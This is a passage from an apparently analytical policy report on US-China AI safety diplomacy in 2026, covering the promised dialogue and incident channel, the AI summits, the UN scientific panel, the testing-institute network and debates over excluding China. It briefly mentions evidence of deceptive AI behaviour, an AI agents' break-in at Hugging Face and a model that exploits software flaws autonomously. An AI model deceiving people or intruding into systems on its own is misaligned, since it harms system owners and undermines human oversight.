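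The two presidents probably still said something of the kind to each other. Bessent was in the room, and human control was the only point on AI that Xinhua attributed to Xi that day. Xi had already accepted a narrower principle for nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024, so he would have conceded little by agreeing with Trump that people should make the major military decisions.

It is much less certain that they reached an agreement. Leaders can voice the same opinion in a meeting without accepting a rule, and so far only the American side has described this as a rule. The two governments could easily have published a sentence on AI, as they did after Lima. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit,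 signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The declaration would have been a suitable place for a line on AI, but it did not include one, and the public record does not show why. Russia may have objected, the idea may have come up too late, or one side may have preferred to leave it unwritten.

Trump then announced another agreement at a White House press conference, also on 20 November. He joked that super intelligence "may be too super" and said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. He did not describe the guardrails or give a date for negotiating them. Global Times attributed the plan to Trump and reported no confirmation from Beijing.

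The announcement seemed to reverse Trump's position within a day. He had rejected global rules at the APEC summit, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted him with Xi. The two statements are consistent if Trump objects mainly to rules written by international bodies and would accept rules he made with Xi alone. He told reporters that the United States and China were the only leading players in the field, and that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing quoted by Global Times, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. His interpretation fits both of Trump's remarks and most of what Bessent has said. Such an approach would give China little reason to sign unless the guardrails limit American developers as much as Chinese ones.

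### Whether the November exchange took place

As of 24 November, there is no known public record of a separate session of the AI dialogue that month. Neither government is known to have announced a date, place or delegation for one.

The silence is noticeable because both governments were holding other meetings and Beijing was publicising them. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval safety talks took place in Shanghai during the week of the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the new Board of Trade, set up to manage tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. A formal session of the AI dialogue would have been an obvious thing to announce too, especially for Beijing, which wants credit for supporting AI governance.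 The lack of an announcement is evidence against a separate session, but officials may have met privately, and six days of the month remained when VOA published its report.

The governments may also have counted the Shenzhen summit as the exchange. The Korea Times read the American promise that way in September, before either side had said anything about the format. Bessent's speech supports this reading, since he said the summit itself would advance the dialogue. If so, both governments could claim to have kept their promise. The known participants would be Trump, Xi, Bessent and Rubio, none of whom specializes in testing AI models.

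If the summit itself was the exchange, it had little substance. The leaders had to cover trade, Taiwan and drug enforcement in about an hour, and Trump also brought up Iran. That left hardly any time to compare methods for testing a frontier model. Aides may have exchanged papers on testing beforehand, but there is no public sign that they did.

The incident channel is in a similar state. Both governments have confirmed in writing that they will create it, but neither is known to have announced that it works. Until they do, it is safest to say that they have agreed to build a channel, because calling it a "hotline", as some reports do, can suggest that it is already in use.

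### What is planned for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in December, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. They confirmed the plan during Xi's visit in September, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). There is no known published AI agenda for the meeting, and neither leader has said the guardrails or a written statement on military AI will be ready by then.

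Trade and chip controls could easily take up the time in Miami. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Chinese officials need to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop further export controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats in the new Congress, which convenes in January, to press for stricter controls on AI chips. Beijing therefore has good reason to use the meeting to protect its access to chips. It could offer progress on AI safety in return, or withhold it.

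Xi said in Shenzhen that communication between the two countries' teams should "keep pace" with communication between the presidents. Wu Xinbo, head of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, told Global Times that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. For AI, this would mean naming the people who run the channel and agreeing on what they must report. The two governments could do both before Miami without settling anything about chips.

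The table lists what one or both governments presented in 2026 as agreed or expected on AI, and the status of each item as of 24 November.

| Date | Commitment and wording | Written or oral | Confirmed by | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May; announced 19 May | "Launch" a dialogue on AI between the governments | Oral, by a Chinese spokesman | China in May; both governments in September | Partly: the trade teams discussed AI in September |
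| 25–26 September | A dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | Written, in two separate texts | Both governments | Founded on paper; no known list of members or tasks |
| 25–26 September | Next exchange "by November 2026" (US) or "in November 2026" (China) | Written, in two separate texts | Both governments | Unclear: the leaders met on 19 November; no known record of a separate session |
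| 25–26 September | A "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents | Written, in two separate texts | Both governments | No known announcement that it works |
| 25 September | Use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI | Written, in the American text | United States; China "respects" the American wording | By Washington only |
| 10 November | Exchange "best practices" for testing models and keeping human judgment in command | Oral, in Bessent's prepared speech; an expectation, not a promise | United States only | No known record |
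| 19 November; disclosed 20 November | "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Oral, in Bessent's television interview | United States only; absent from the Chinese account | Impossible to tell without a text |
| Announced 20 November | "Joint guardrails" on super intelligence | Oral, at Trump's press conference | United States only; no known Chinese confirmation | No details or date |

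## Where China and Western countries already meet on AI safety

The official US-China dialogue has been mostly nominal, but since 2023 China has taken part in most of the other bodies that deal with AI safety, alongside America's closest allies and often the United States itself. The main exception is the network of government institutes that work out how to test advanced models. China's participation in the other bodies settles the simplest part of the dispute, which is whether it can take part at all.

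### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite some fierce opposition. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, resolving to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China backed a plan for states to help test new models before release.

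The same split appeared at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. Chinese representatives attended, but China did not join the Seoul Statement, in which governments committed to building a network of AI safety institutes. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did sign the voluntary safety commitments that companies made there (*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, DigiChina, Stanford, 2025).

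At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Vance's remark about "hand-wringing" comes from his speech there. A year later, in New Delhi, China and the United States both endorsed the final declaration. When it came out, 86 countries and two international organisations had adopted it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Indian government portal Vikaspedia later put the total at 91.

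| Summit | China | United States | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Declaration on frontier AI risks and shared research |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Attended but did not join the statement; Zhipu AI signed the company commitments | Signed | Plan for a network of institutes; voluntary company commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
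| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Non-binding declaration on the impact of AI |

China and the United States have each stayed out of one summit text, so the summits give little support to the idea that China is the one blocking agreement. Who was president does not fully explain the American record either, since the Trump administration rejected the Paris text and accepted the New Delhi declaration. The two texts that both countries joined were easy to sign. The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments, and Fortune (2026) described its principles as inclusive and "human-centric" AI development. China did not join the Seoul Statement, which asked governments to build something together.

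The summits also moved away from safety as they grew. The British called theirs a safety summit, the French called theirs an "action" summit, and the Indians chose "impact". Fortune reported that many who went to New Delhi wanted to stop the benefits of AI from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. Much of the world sees Washington and Beijing as the same problem on that question, which gives both governments a reason to sign a mild statement. A joint signature in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of cooperation on dangerous AI than the one at Bletchley was.

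### The safety report and the UN panel

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report, a book-length review of what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It does not make policy recommendations. Britain funds it, and its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in the field. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

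China has taken part in all three editions of the report. Its government nominated an expert to the international panel that advised the writers of the interim and first full editions, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, served as senior advisers. China was again among the 30 or so countries and organisations that backed the 2026 edition. The United States took part in the earlier editions but did not back this one. Advisers comment on drafts and Bengio's team writes the text, so a Chinese nomination does not mean that the Chinese government accepts every conclusion, but Chinese officials cannot easily dismiss the report as a Western document written without consulting them.

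The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to the Russian expert.

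The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and made the same complaint about the planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance. She argued that the UN should leave alone the technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She did not object to China's presence, and her argument would apply equally to a panel without any Chinese members.

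According to Fudan University, two of the panel's 40 members are Chinese: Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing arm, and Haitao Song, who runs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. A list from the research institute IISD shows two American nominees. Members serve in a personal capacity, so American scientists could join even though their government voted against the panel.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, so catastrophic risk is only part of it. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, warned of growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The two Chinese members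 put their names to the report, but this warning was Bengio's own comment in the press release.

The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. Every government has an equal seat in the Dialogue. The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before it opened. They found that only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

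In February, China's delegate also urged the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The submissions suggest that this priority puts Beijing close to the majority of governments, though it is sometimes taken for a Chinese way of changing the subject. They also suggest that the people who worry most about runaway systems are unusual at the UN. The Geneva meeting ended with a non-binding call for what Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) described as an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance.

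The UN has two other limits as a place for safety work. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, admitted in Geneva that agreement among 193 countries is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Meetings between governments also usually leave out the companies that build the models. A new UN-launched commission includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft and one from ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, but its job is to widen access and build trust, and it has no regulatory role.

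### The network of institutes that works without China

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them, but individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings.

The reason is still unclear. DigiChina listed the explanations that observers were discussing privately. Chinese bureaucracy may have been too slow to set up an institute, the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina thought the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

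In February 2025, a group of Chinese research institutions presented itself in Paris as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, ready to represent the country in talks with them. The network still had the same ten members in 2026 as at its founding. Members could still object that the Chinese body is a consortium and not clearly a government office. But China no longer lacks a body to send, so its absence reflects a choice by China, the members, or both. There is no known public record of a Chinese application or of a refusal.

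In late 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government. The new name omits the word "safety", and the network's work became, if anything, more technical.

Members met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the guide, which is for outside organisations that test models. It covers how to decide what a test is for, how to pick suitable benchmarks, and how to run tests so that two evaluators can compare their results. It also covers capability elicitation, which means working on a model until it shows the best it can do. A tester who skips this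 step may wrongly report that a model cannot do something dangerous.

The guide is public, so a Chinese evaluator can read it. But China has no say in what goes into it and no place in the joint exercises where members try out their methods on the same models. In a companion piece, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible about evaluations, except for sensitive details such as test data on chemical or biological weapons and working methods for defeating a model's safeguards. Members have therefore begun to discuss which parts of testing to make public and which to guard. They need that distinction even if China stays out, and they would need it before letting China into any of the work.

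Some routes for contact don't require membership. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the new Chinese body as a chance for foreigners to engage on AI safety and learn how China's approach to frontier AI is developing. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposed linking the institutes' work with the UN panel, where Chinese and American experts already sit. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, wanted a more global understanding of what to measure. She was not trying to bring Beijing into the institutes' work, but the link would give it a way to take part. Nothing suggests that the institutes have taken up the idea, and it is awkward for at least the American one because the United States voted against the panel.

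### What scientists and former officials discuss

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series that produced the Ditchley and Beijing statements, had issued four statements by mid-2025. Regular participants have included Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

Each statement contains at least one demand that a government could turn into a rule. At Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they set red lines, including that no AI system should be able to carry out a cyberattack on its own that causes serious financial losses. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies through model registration, incident reporting and agreed warning signs that would trigger action. In Shanghai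 in July 2025, they called for outside evaluation of powerful models before release and for verifiable international red lines.

No government has adopted the one-third rule. The red line on cyberattacks looks less far-fetched than it did in 2024, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The statements have become more practical over time, moving from how much companies should spend to how to verify that they have kept their promises. This is some progress, but the scientists who attend these meetings mostly agreed with each other already, and they don't represent opinion in either country, still less in either army.

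The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has a narrower subject, AI and national security, and a different sort of participant, including the former American officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman. It has run for seven years, through some very bad periods in relations. Hass and Edelman discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded after Edelman had appeared at a UN conference with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian. They say the dialogue has survived because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Both sides worry that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks.

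Edelman was struck to hear from Beijing that the technology is moving faster than the government can keep up with. This is a cliché among American officials, but it is a larger admission from a government that prides itself on control. Hass added that progress has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden advance. His account is plausible, but it is hard to disprove, which suits people who run dialogues.

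Neither man claims that unofficial talks can replace official ones. Edelman said that participants in an unofficial dialogue can never claim more access than governments have, and that its value lies in trying out ideas that officials can later deny. Officials rarely have time to discuss one question for a hundred hours, so they depend on outsiders to do some of the thinking.

Few of these conversations deal with the most severe risks. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, counted eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024, of which only two focused on the safety of frontier models. The count is more than two years old and does not measure what the dialogues achieved.

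The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities is semi-official. It came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, which the country's government supported. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from leading American and Chinese institutions. The participants sorted the open problems into three groups: assessing how dangerous a system is, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems after release.

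The Consensus's most useful idea for the present dispute is that rivals can share an interest in some research. Competing aircraft makers exchange safety information because a crash hurts all of them, and the participants thought that parts of AI safety work in the same way. They agreed on a list of things to study but did not set up a laboratory, budget or joint team. Finlay names the Consensus among several efforts that have been "largely moving in isolation", which suggests that even sympathetic people have not yet found a way to build on it.

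### Have unofficial proposals reached official texts?

People who run unofficial talks would like to show that governments use their ideas. Three official texts resemble ideas that experts had discussed earlier, but each text has another explanation that is at least as good.

If unofficial talks influenced any official agreement, the most likely one is the Lima statement of November 2024, because it was the first understanding on AI that the US and Chinese governments both published in nearly the same words. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had by then spent about five years discussing AI and national security. But American officials had been seeking the statement's promise, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, since well before Lima, and did not need a dialogue to suggest it. The unofficial talks may have helped Chinese experts explain the American position at home,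 which would be a real contribution, though no published document shows that they did.

The company commitments from Seoul are closer in content to the Beijing statement. Two months after the scientists met in Beijing, Zhipu AI and its Western competitors promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Such a limit is much like a red line. However, some American developers had published similar policies in 2023, before the Beijing statement, and the commitments are more likely to have been based on those.

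The incident channel of September 2026 is similar to what the scientists had requested in the Venice statement two years earlier, when they asked states to report AI incidents. The Hugging Face break-in, two months before the summit, gave both governments a much more immediate reason to set up the channel. Hass had called the 2024 talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and in the summer he gave both governments the standard diplomatic advice to agree on an agenda before they met. The two September texts matched almost word for word.

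The evidence of influence is therefore weak. It consists of similar content and a plausible order of events, and no one in office has said where the idea came from. The evidence would probably look weak even if the influence were strong, because of the deniability Edelman describes. An official who can disown an idea when it fails is also unlikely to credit a foreign professor when it succeeds.

Influence is easier to see in the people involved than in the texts. Bengio has signed the scientists' statements and leads both the safety report and the UN panel. Yao has also signed them, advised on the safety report, and was on the programme at the Paris debut of China's counterpart to the institutes. When the same few scientists advise their governments and talk to each other, ideas will spread without a written record. But this also makes the arrangement dependent on a handful of elderly computer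 scientists, and it is not obvious who would replace them if they stopped attending.

### American allies with their own line to Beijing

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Australia agreed to hold its own AI dialogue with China. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese met Xi in Shenzhen and then Premier Li Qiang in Beijing, where the two governments issued a joint statement. In September, Albanese had urged Washington and Beijing to cooperate on AI risks, according to Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026).

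In the eighth point of that statement, a single sentence, the two sides agree to set up a dialogue mechanism to exchange views on AI *anquan* (safety or security), governance and applications. Xinhua's *中澳总理年度会晤联合成果声明（全文）* (2026) contains the full text. The statement gives no date for a first meeting and names no agency to run the dialogue, though it sets 2027 for the next round of several older dialogues. Berliner Zeitung's *China und Australien* noted that the agreement does not include joint development of AI.

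This goes no further in substance than what Washington agreed to in September, but the form is better because Australia and China published a single text, so neither can later claim to have agreed to something else. It also shows that an American ally with serious military differences and recent trade disputes with China sees no contradiction in talking to Beijing about AI.

The word "applications" is a sign that the talks between Australia and China could easily end up being mainly about business. *中澳總理會晤 雙方同意建AI對話機制*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that Li told Albanese he wanted AI to be one of the highlights of their commercial cooperation, along with electric cars, and that Albanese also spoke of speeding up cooperation on AI. The talks may also run into American pressure. In the summer, Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong both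 to its camp and to China's new organisation, WAICO, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Australia could fairly answer that an exchange of views does not involve membership.

Singapore, a close American security partner though not a treaty ally, has pursued cooperation more quietly. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, met Li the day after Albanese did. Both leaders spoke of deeper cooperation on AI, though the published summary did not specifically mention safety. Singapore has contributed more as a host, bringing Chinese and American researchers together for the Consensus. It also belongs to the institute network.

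The European Union discussed AI with China, among other topics, at a high-level digital dialogue in Beijing in September 2023. France went further on its own in May 2024, a week before the Geneva talks, when Xi and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. China later signed the statement at Macron's summit in Paris. Britain has worked with China mostly through projects it hosts or funds, above all the Bletchley summit and the safety report. It also coordinates the network that China has not joined, so British officials are unusually well placed if they want to help China and the network's members understand each other.

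These allies can keep talking to China when Washington and Beijing are not speaking, and most of them did so during the gap in 2025. But they cannot settle much. The Australian government, for example, does not control advanced chips or the companies that build the leading models, so it cannot give Chinese officials what they wanted in Geneva or promise them anything about how American laboratories will behave.

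| Body | Chinese role | Western role | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Attended all four; signed three of the main government texts | Britain and France hosted; the United States signed three of the four | Non-binding declarations |
| International AI Safety Report | Nominated an expert; Tsinghua scientists advised; backed the 2026 edition | Britain funds it and a Canadian chairs it; the United States did not back the 2026 edition | Reviews of evidence, without policy advice |
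| UN scientific panel | Two members; voted for the appointments | Allies voted for; the United States voted against but has two nominees on it | Evidence reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | Equal seat; favours capacity-building | Estonia co-chaired; the United States objected to the process | Discussion and general calls for action |
| Network of institutes | Not a member; some experts joined meetings in 2024 | Nine of the ten founders are the United States, its allies or close partners; Britain coordinates | Testing guides and joint exercises |
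| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading scientists take part and sign | The same | Statements with specific demands, binding on nobody |
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Tsinghua runs the Chinese side | Brookings runs the American side | Ideas that officials may use or disown |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers contributed | Researchers and companies contributed; Singapore hosted | List of research priorities |
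| Australia-China AI dialogue | Agreed in November 2026 | The Australian government is the partner | Exchange of views; no known first date |

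## The case for keeping China out, or for democracies agreeing first

Critics of this contact with Beijing fall into two groups. Some think China has no place in AI safety work because of the kind of state it is. Others think democracies should agree on rules among themselves, build up a lead in AI, and then deal with China from strength. Only the second group can consistently support an incident channel with Beijing today.

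### Who says China has no place

A week before the Bletchley summit, former British prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw China's invitation. According to City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome a state that had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". She wrote that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and that "no reasonable person" expected it to keep to a summit agreement. Others likened the invitation to "appeasement", according to Forrest and Devlin's *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023).

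Truss's precedent was the British government's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from the country's 5G networks. The comparison is odd, because a country that runs its phone networks on Chinese equipment depends on the supplier for years, whereas a Chinese vice minister's attendance at a two-day conference gave Beijing no leverage over British infrastructure.

It is hard to find an American legislator or official who has gone as far as Truss in public. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, came close after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He told Semafor's *Debatable* that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and would be "very wary" of talks, which he thought would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. But he accepted that cooperation was possible in principle and said only that he did not see "the path right now".

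In 2024 a group of Republican senators demanded an end to American science and technology cooperation with China because they doubted that the safeguards on that cooperation could prevent the "illicit transfer of knowledge", according to the Associated Press' *Republican senators demand an end to science and tech cooperation with China* (2024). Their demand would also have ruled out government-backed research with China on AI safety.

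Some of Trump's officials seem to have shared these doubts. A week before Xi's visit in September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported that the president's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all. It said that unnamed top officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. Trump still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel eight days after the report.

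The disagreement does not follow party lines. Semafor also quoted Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, who were both open to talks. In September the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on the development, testing and use of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

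### The argument and its missing premise

Put together, the objections make an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A rival state will use safety talks for other purposes: to get hold of technology, to gain time or to look respectable.
2. Nobody can rely on its promises.
3. Its values shape what it means by safety, so a shared text would only hide a disagreement.

Democracies would therefore gain nothing from cooperating with China and might lose by it.

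The fear about technology, which Blumenthal and the Republican senators both raised, is the most concrete of these concerns. The worry that talks are a way to gain time is reasonable, since CSIS saw that motive behind the May summit. But talks gain one side time only if the other holds back during them, and Washington tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting.

Truss seems to have worried most about giving China respectability, which is the hardest harm to measure. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* reports that Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator, complained in September that Republican senators had blocked his resolution condemning China's intimidation of critics abroad while Xi was in the United States. Truss would have predicted something like this. But Xi's visit was also about trade and much else, so the AI talks can be only a small part of the reason.

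Critics who doubt that China would keep its promises mostly cite its record in other areas. Truss cited China's "cavalier attitude to international law". Ron Wyden, another Democratic senator, said in September that China had broken "nearly every trade promise it has made", IANS reported. A failure to buy promised farm goods is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat an AI agreement. Trump officials' doubts about verification are more relevant, because they would apply even to a country with a better record.

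Distrust is a good reason to refuse a limit that nobody can check, but a weaker reason to refuse a channel for reporting accidents. If China fails to report an accident, the United States is no worse off than without the channel, unless American officials come to assume that no report means no accident.

Truss's point about values got some support from Beijing in September 2026, when China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately described private thinking in Xi's government. This suggests that, for Chinese leaders, safety begins with the safety of the Party. But a government that fears for its own survival has a selfish motive to keep AI under control, and that motive may last longer than a shared value would. The values problem is worse on subjects where protecting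 the Party endangers other people, such as surveillance or what a chatbot may say about politics. A Western government that signed a text on "safe" AI covering those subjects could end up endorsing censorship.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that other countries can manage the danger without China. Petropoulos disputed this in *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*, the same week Truss wrote her letter. He argued that people can copy a dangerous model cheaply and misuse it from anywhere, so "we are only as safe as the least cautious developer worldwide". He compared shutting China out to disinviting the Soviets from nuclear arms talks.

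Petropoulos's point applies to developers who are both careless and close to the frontier, but he perhaps overstated it, because a careless developer with a weak model does little harm. Excluding Chinese officials from the Bletchley Park summit would not have made any Chinese model safer, and Truss proposed no other way to do that in the parts of her letter that City AM quoted.

### Agreeing first and negotiating from a lead

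Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that Truss also wanted Britain to work with its allies, which may be one reason people confuse the two views. The fullest case for democracies agreeing first comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) starts from the claim that whichever political systems build the most capable AI first will shape the rules for it. Anthropic wants elected governments to shape them. It says the democracies' advantage comes from chips, and that Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, using restricted ones in foreign data centres and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks Washington and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed those routes. It estimated that the United States was then ahead by "at least several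 months", but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain.

A close race makes AI development less safe. Companies feel pressure to release models before taking proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate developers for fear that they might fall behind.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk in early 2025 that with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months of it making sure its own systems were safe. If the two countries were level, he said, it would have no such margin. He would not treat Chinese companies like American competitors because a single law can bind every developer in the United States, but no authority can bind both the American and Chinese governments.

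Neither Amodei nor his company wants to keep China out of safety talks. Amodei told Schneider that he was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation, "but I think we should try". He could imagine treaties or goals that made things 10 per cent safer, which he thought was worthwhile. He thought only really compelling evidence of danger would persuade two rival powers to do more. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to copy methods for making AI more reliable.

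The 2028 paper likewise supports dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety "when possible", and argues that such dialogue will go best while the United States has a large advantage. This support does not extend to model access. Semafor, citing the New York Times, reported that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own.

Amodei went further in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Ryan (2026) describes critically in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. Amodei proposes that outside assessors test every model above a set amount of computing power, and that governments be able to block a release if the assessors find an unacceptable risk. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Abroad, a coalition of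 democracies would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Ryan reads the essay as leaving worldwide participation for later.

Anthropic would profit from much of this because it sells frontier models. In its paper, the company asks Washington to tighten export controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad, all of which would hold back its Chinese competitors or widen its market. In the paper's hopeful scenario for 2028, Chinese AI companies hardly compete outside "a narrow group of autocracies". Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and mandatory testing would burden it too. But claims that support both its safety argument and its sales need independent evidence, especially the claim that a bigger American lead makes everyone safer.

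A lead over China improves safety only if the leading country is willing to give some of it up to make AI safer. Trump rejected calls to slow AI development that September even though the United States was ahead, saying he feared that regulation would cede ground to China. Amodei himself told Schneider that the fear of China jumping ahead was "absolutely correct" as an objection to American rules. A government that wants to avoid regulating can make the same objection with a lead of almost any size. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and the paper does not specify how large it should be before democracies stop extending it and start using it.

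A lead also may not make Beijing more cooperative. Anthropic expects a lead to bring "significant leverage" over China on AI governance. Its paper also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after Mythos came out, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Somebody who feels that way may want to negotiate, or may want to catch up. Wang Yi's complaint about "unilateral absolute advantages" suggests that Chinese diplomats would treat the lead itself as a grievance.

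### What the American-led groups do about safety

Western governments have acted on part of this argument, mainly on chips and supply chains. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France in June 2026 and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports this alongside Wang Yi's announcement, made as the summit ended, that Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation that any country could join.

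Early access to a model like Mythos can improve safety by letting a partner repair its systems before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month with Mythos than in all of 2025. But deciding who may use a model is different from deciding what tests it must pass, and the Evian discussion is not known to have produced rules for either.

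The main American grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched on 12 December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes it as an effort to build a coalition to compete with China on the supply chains that AI depends on. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, told Congress it was "a coalition for the AI age", New India Abroad reported. Around the launch, the State Department said the project was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. Helberg has been blunter, warning in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that opponents use dependency "as a leash".

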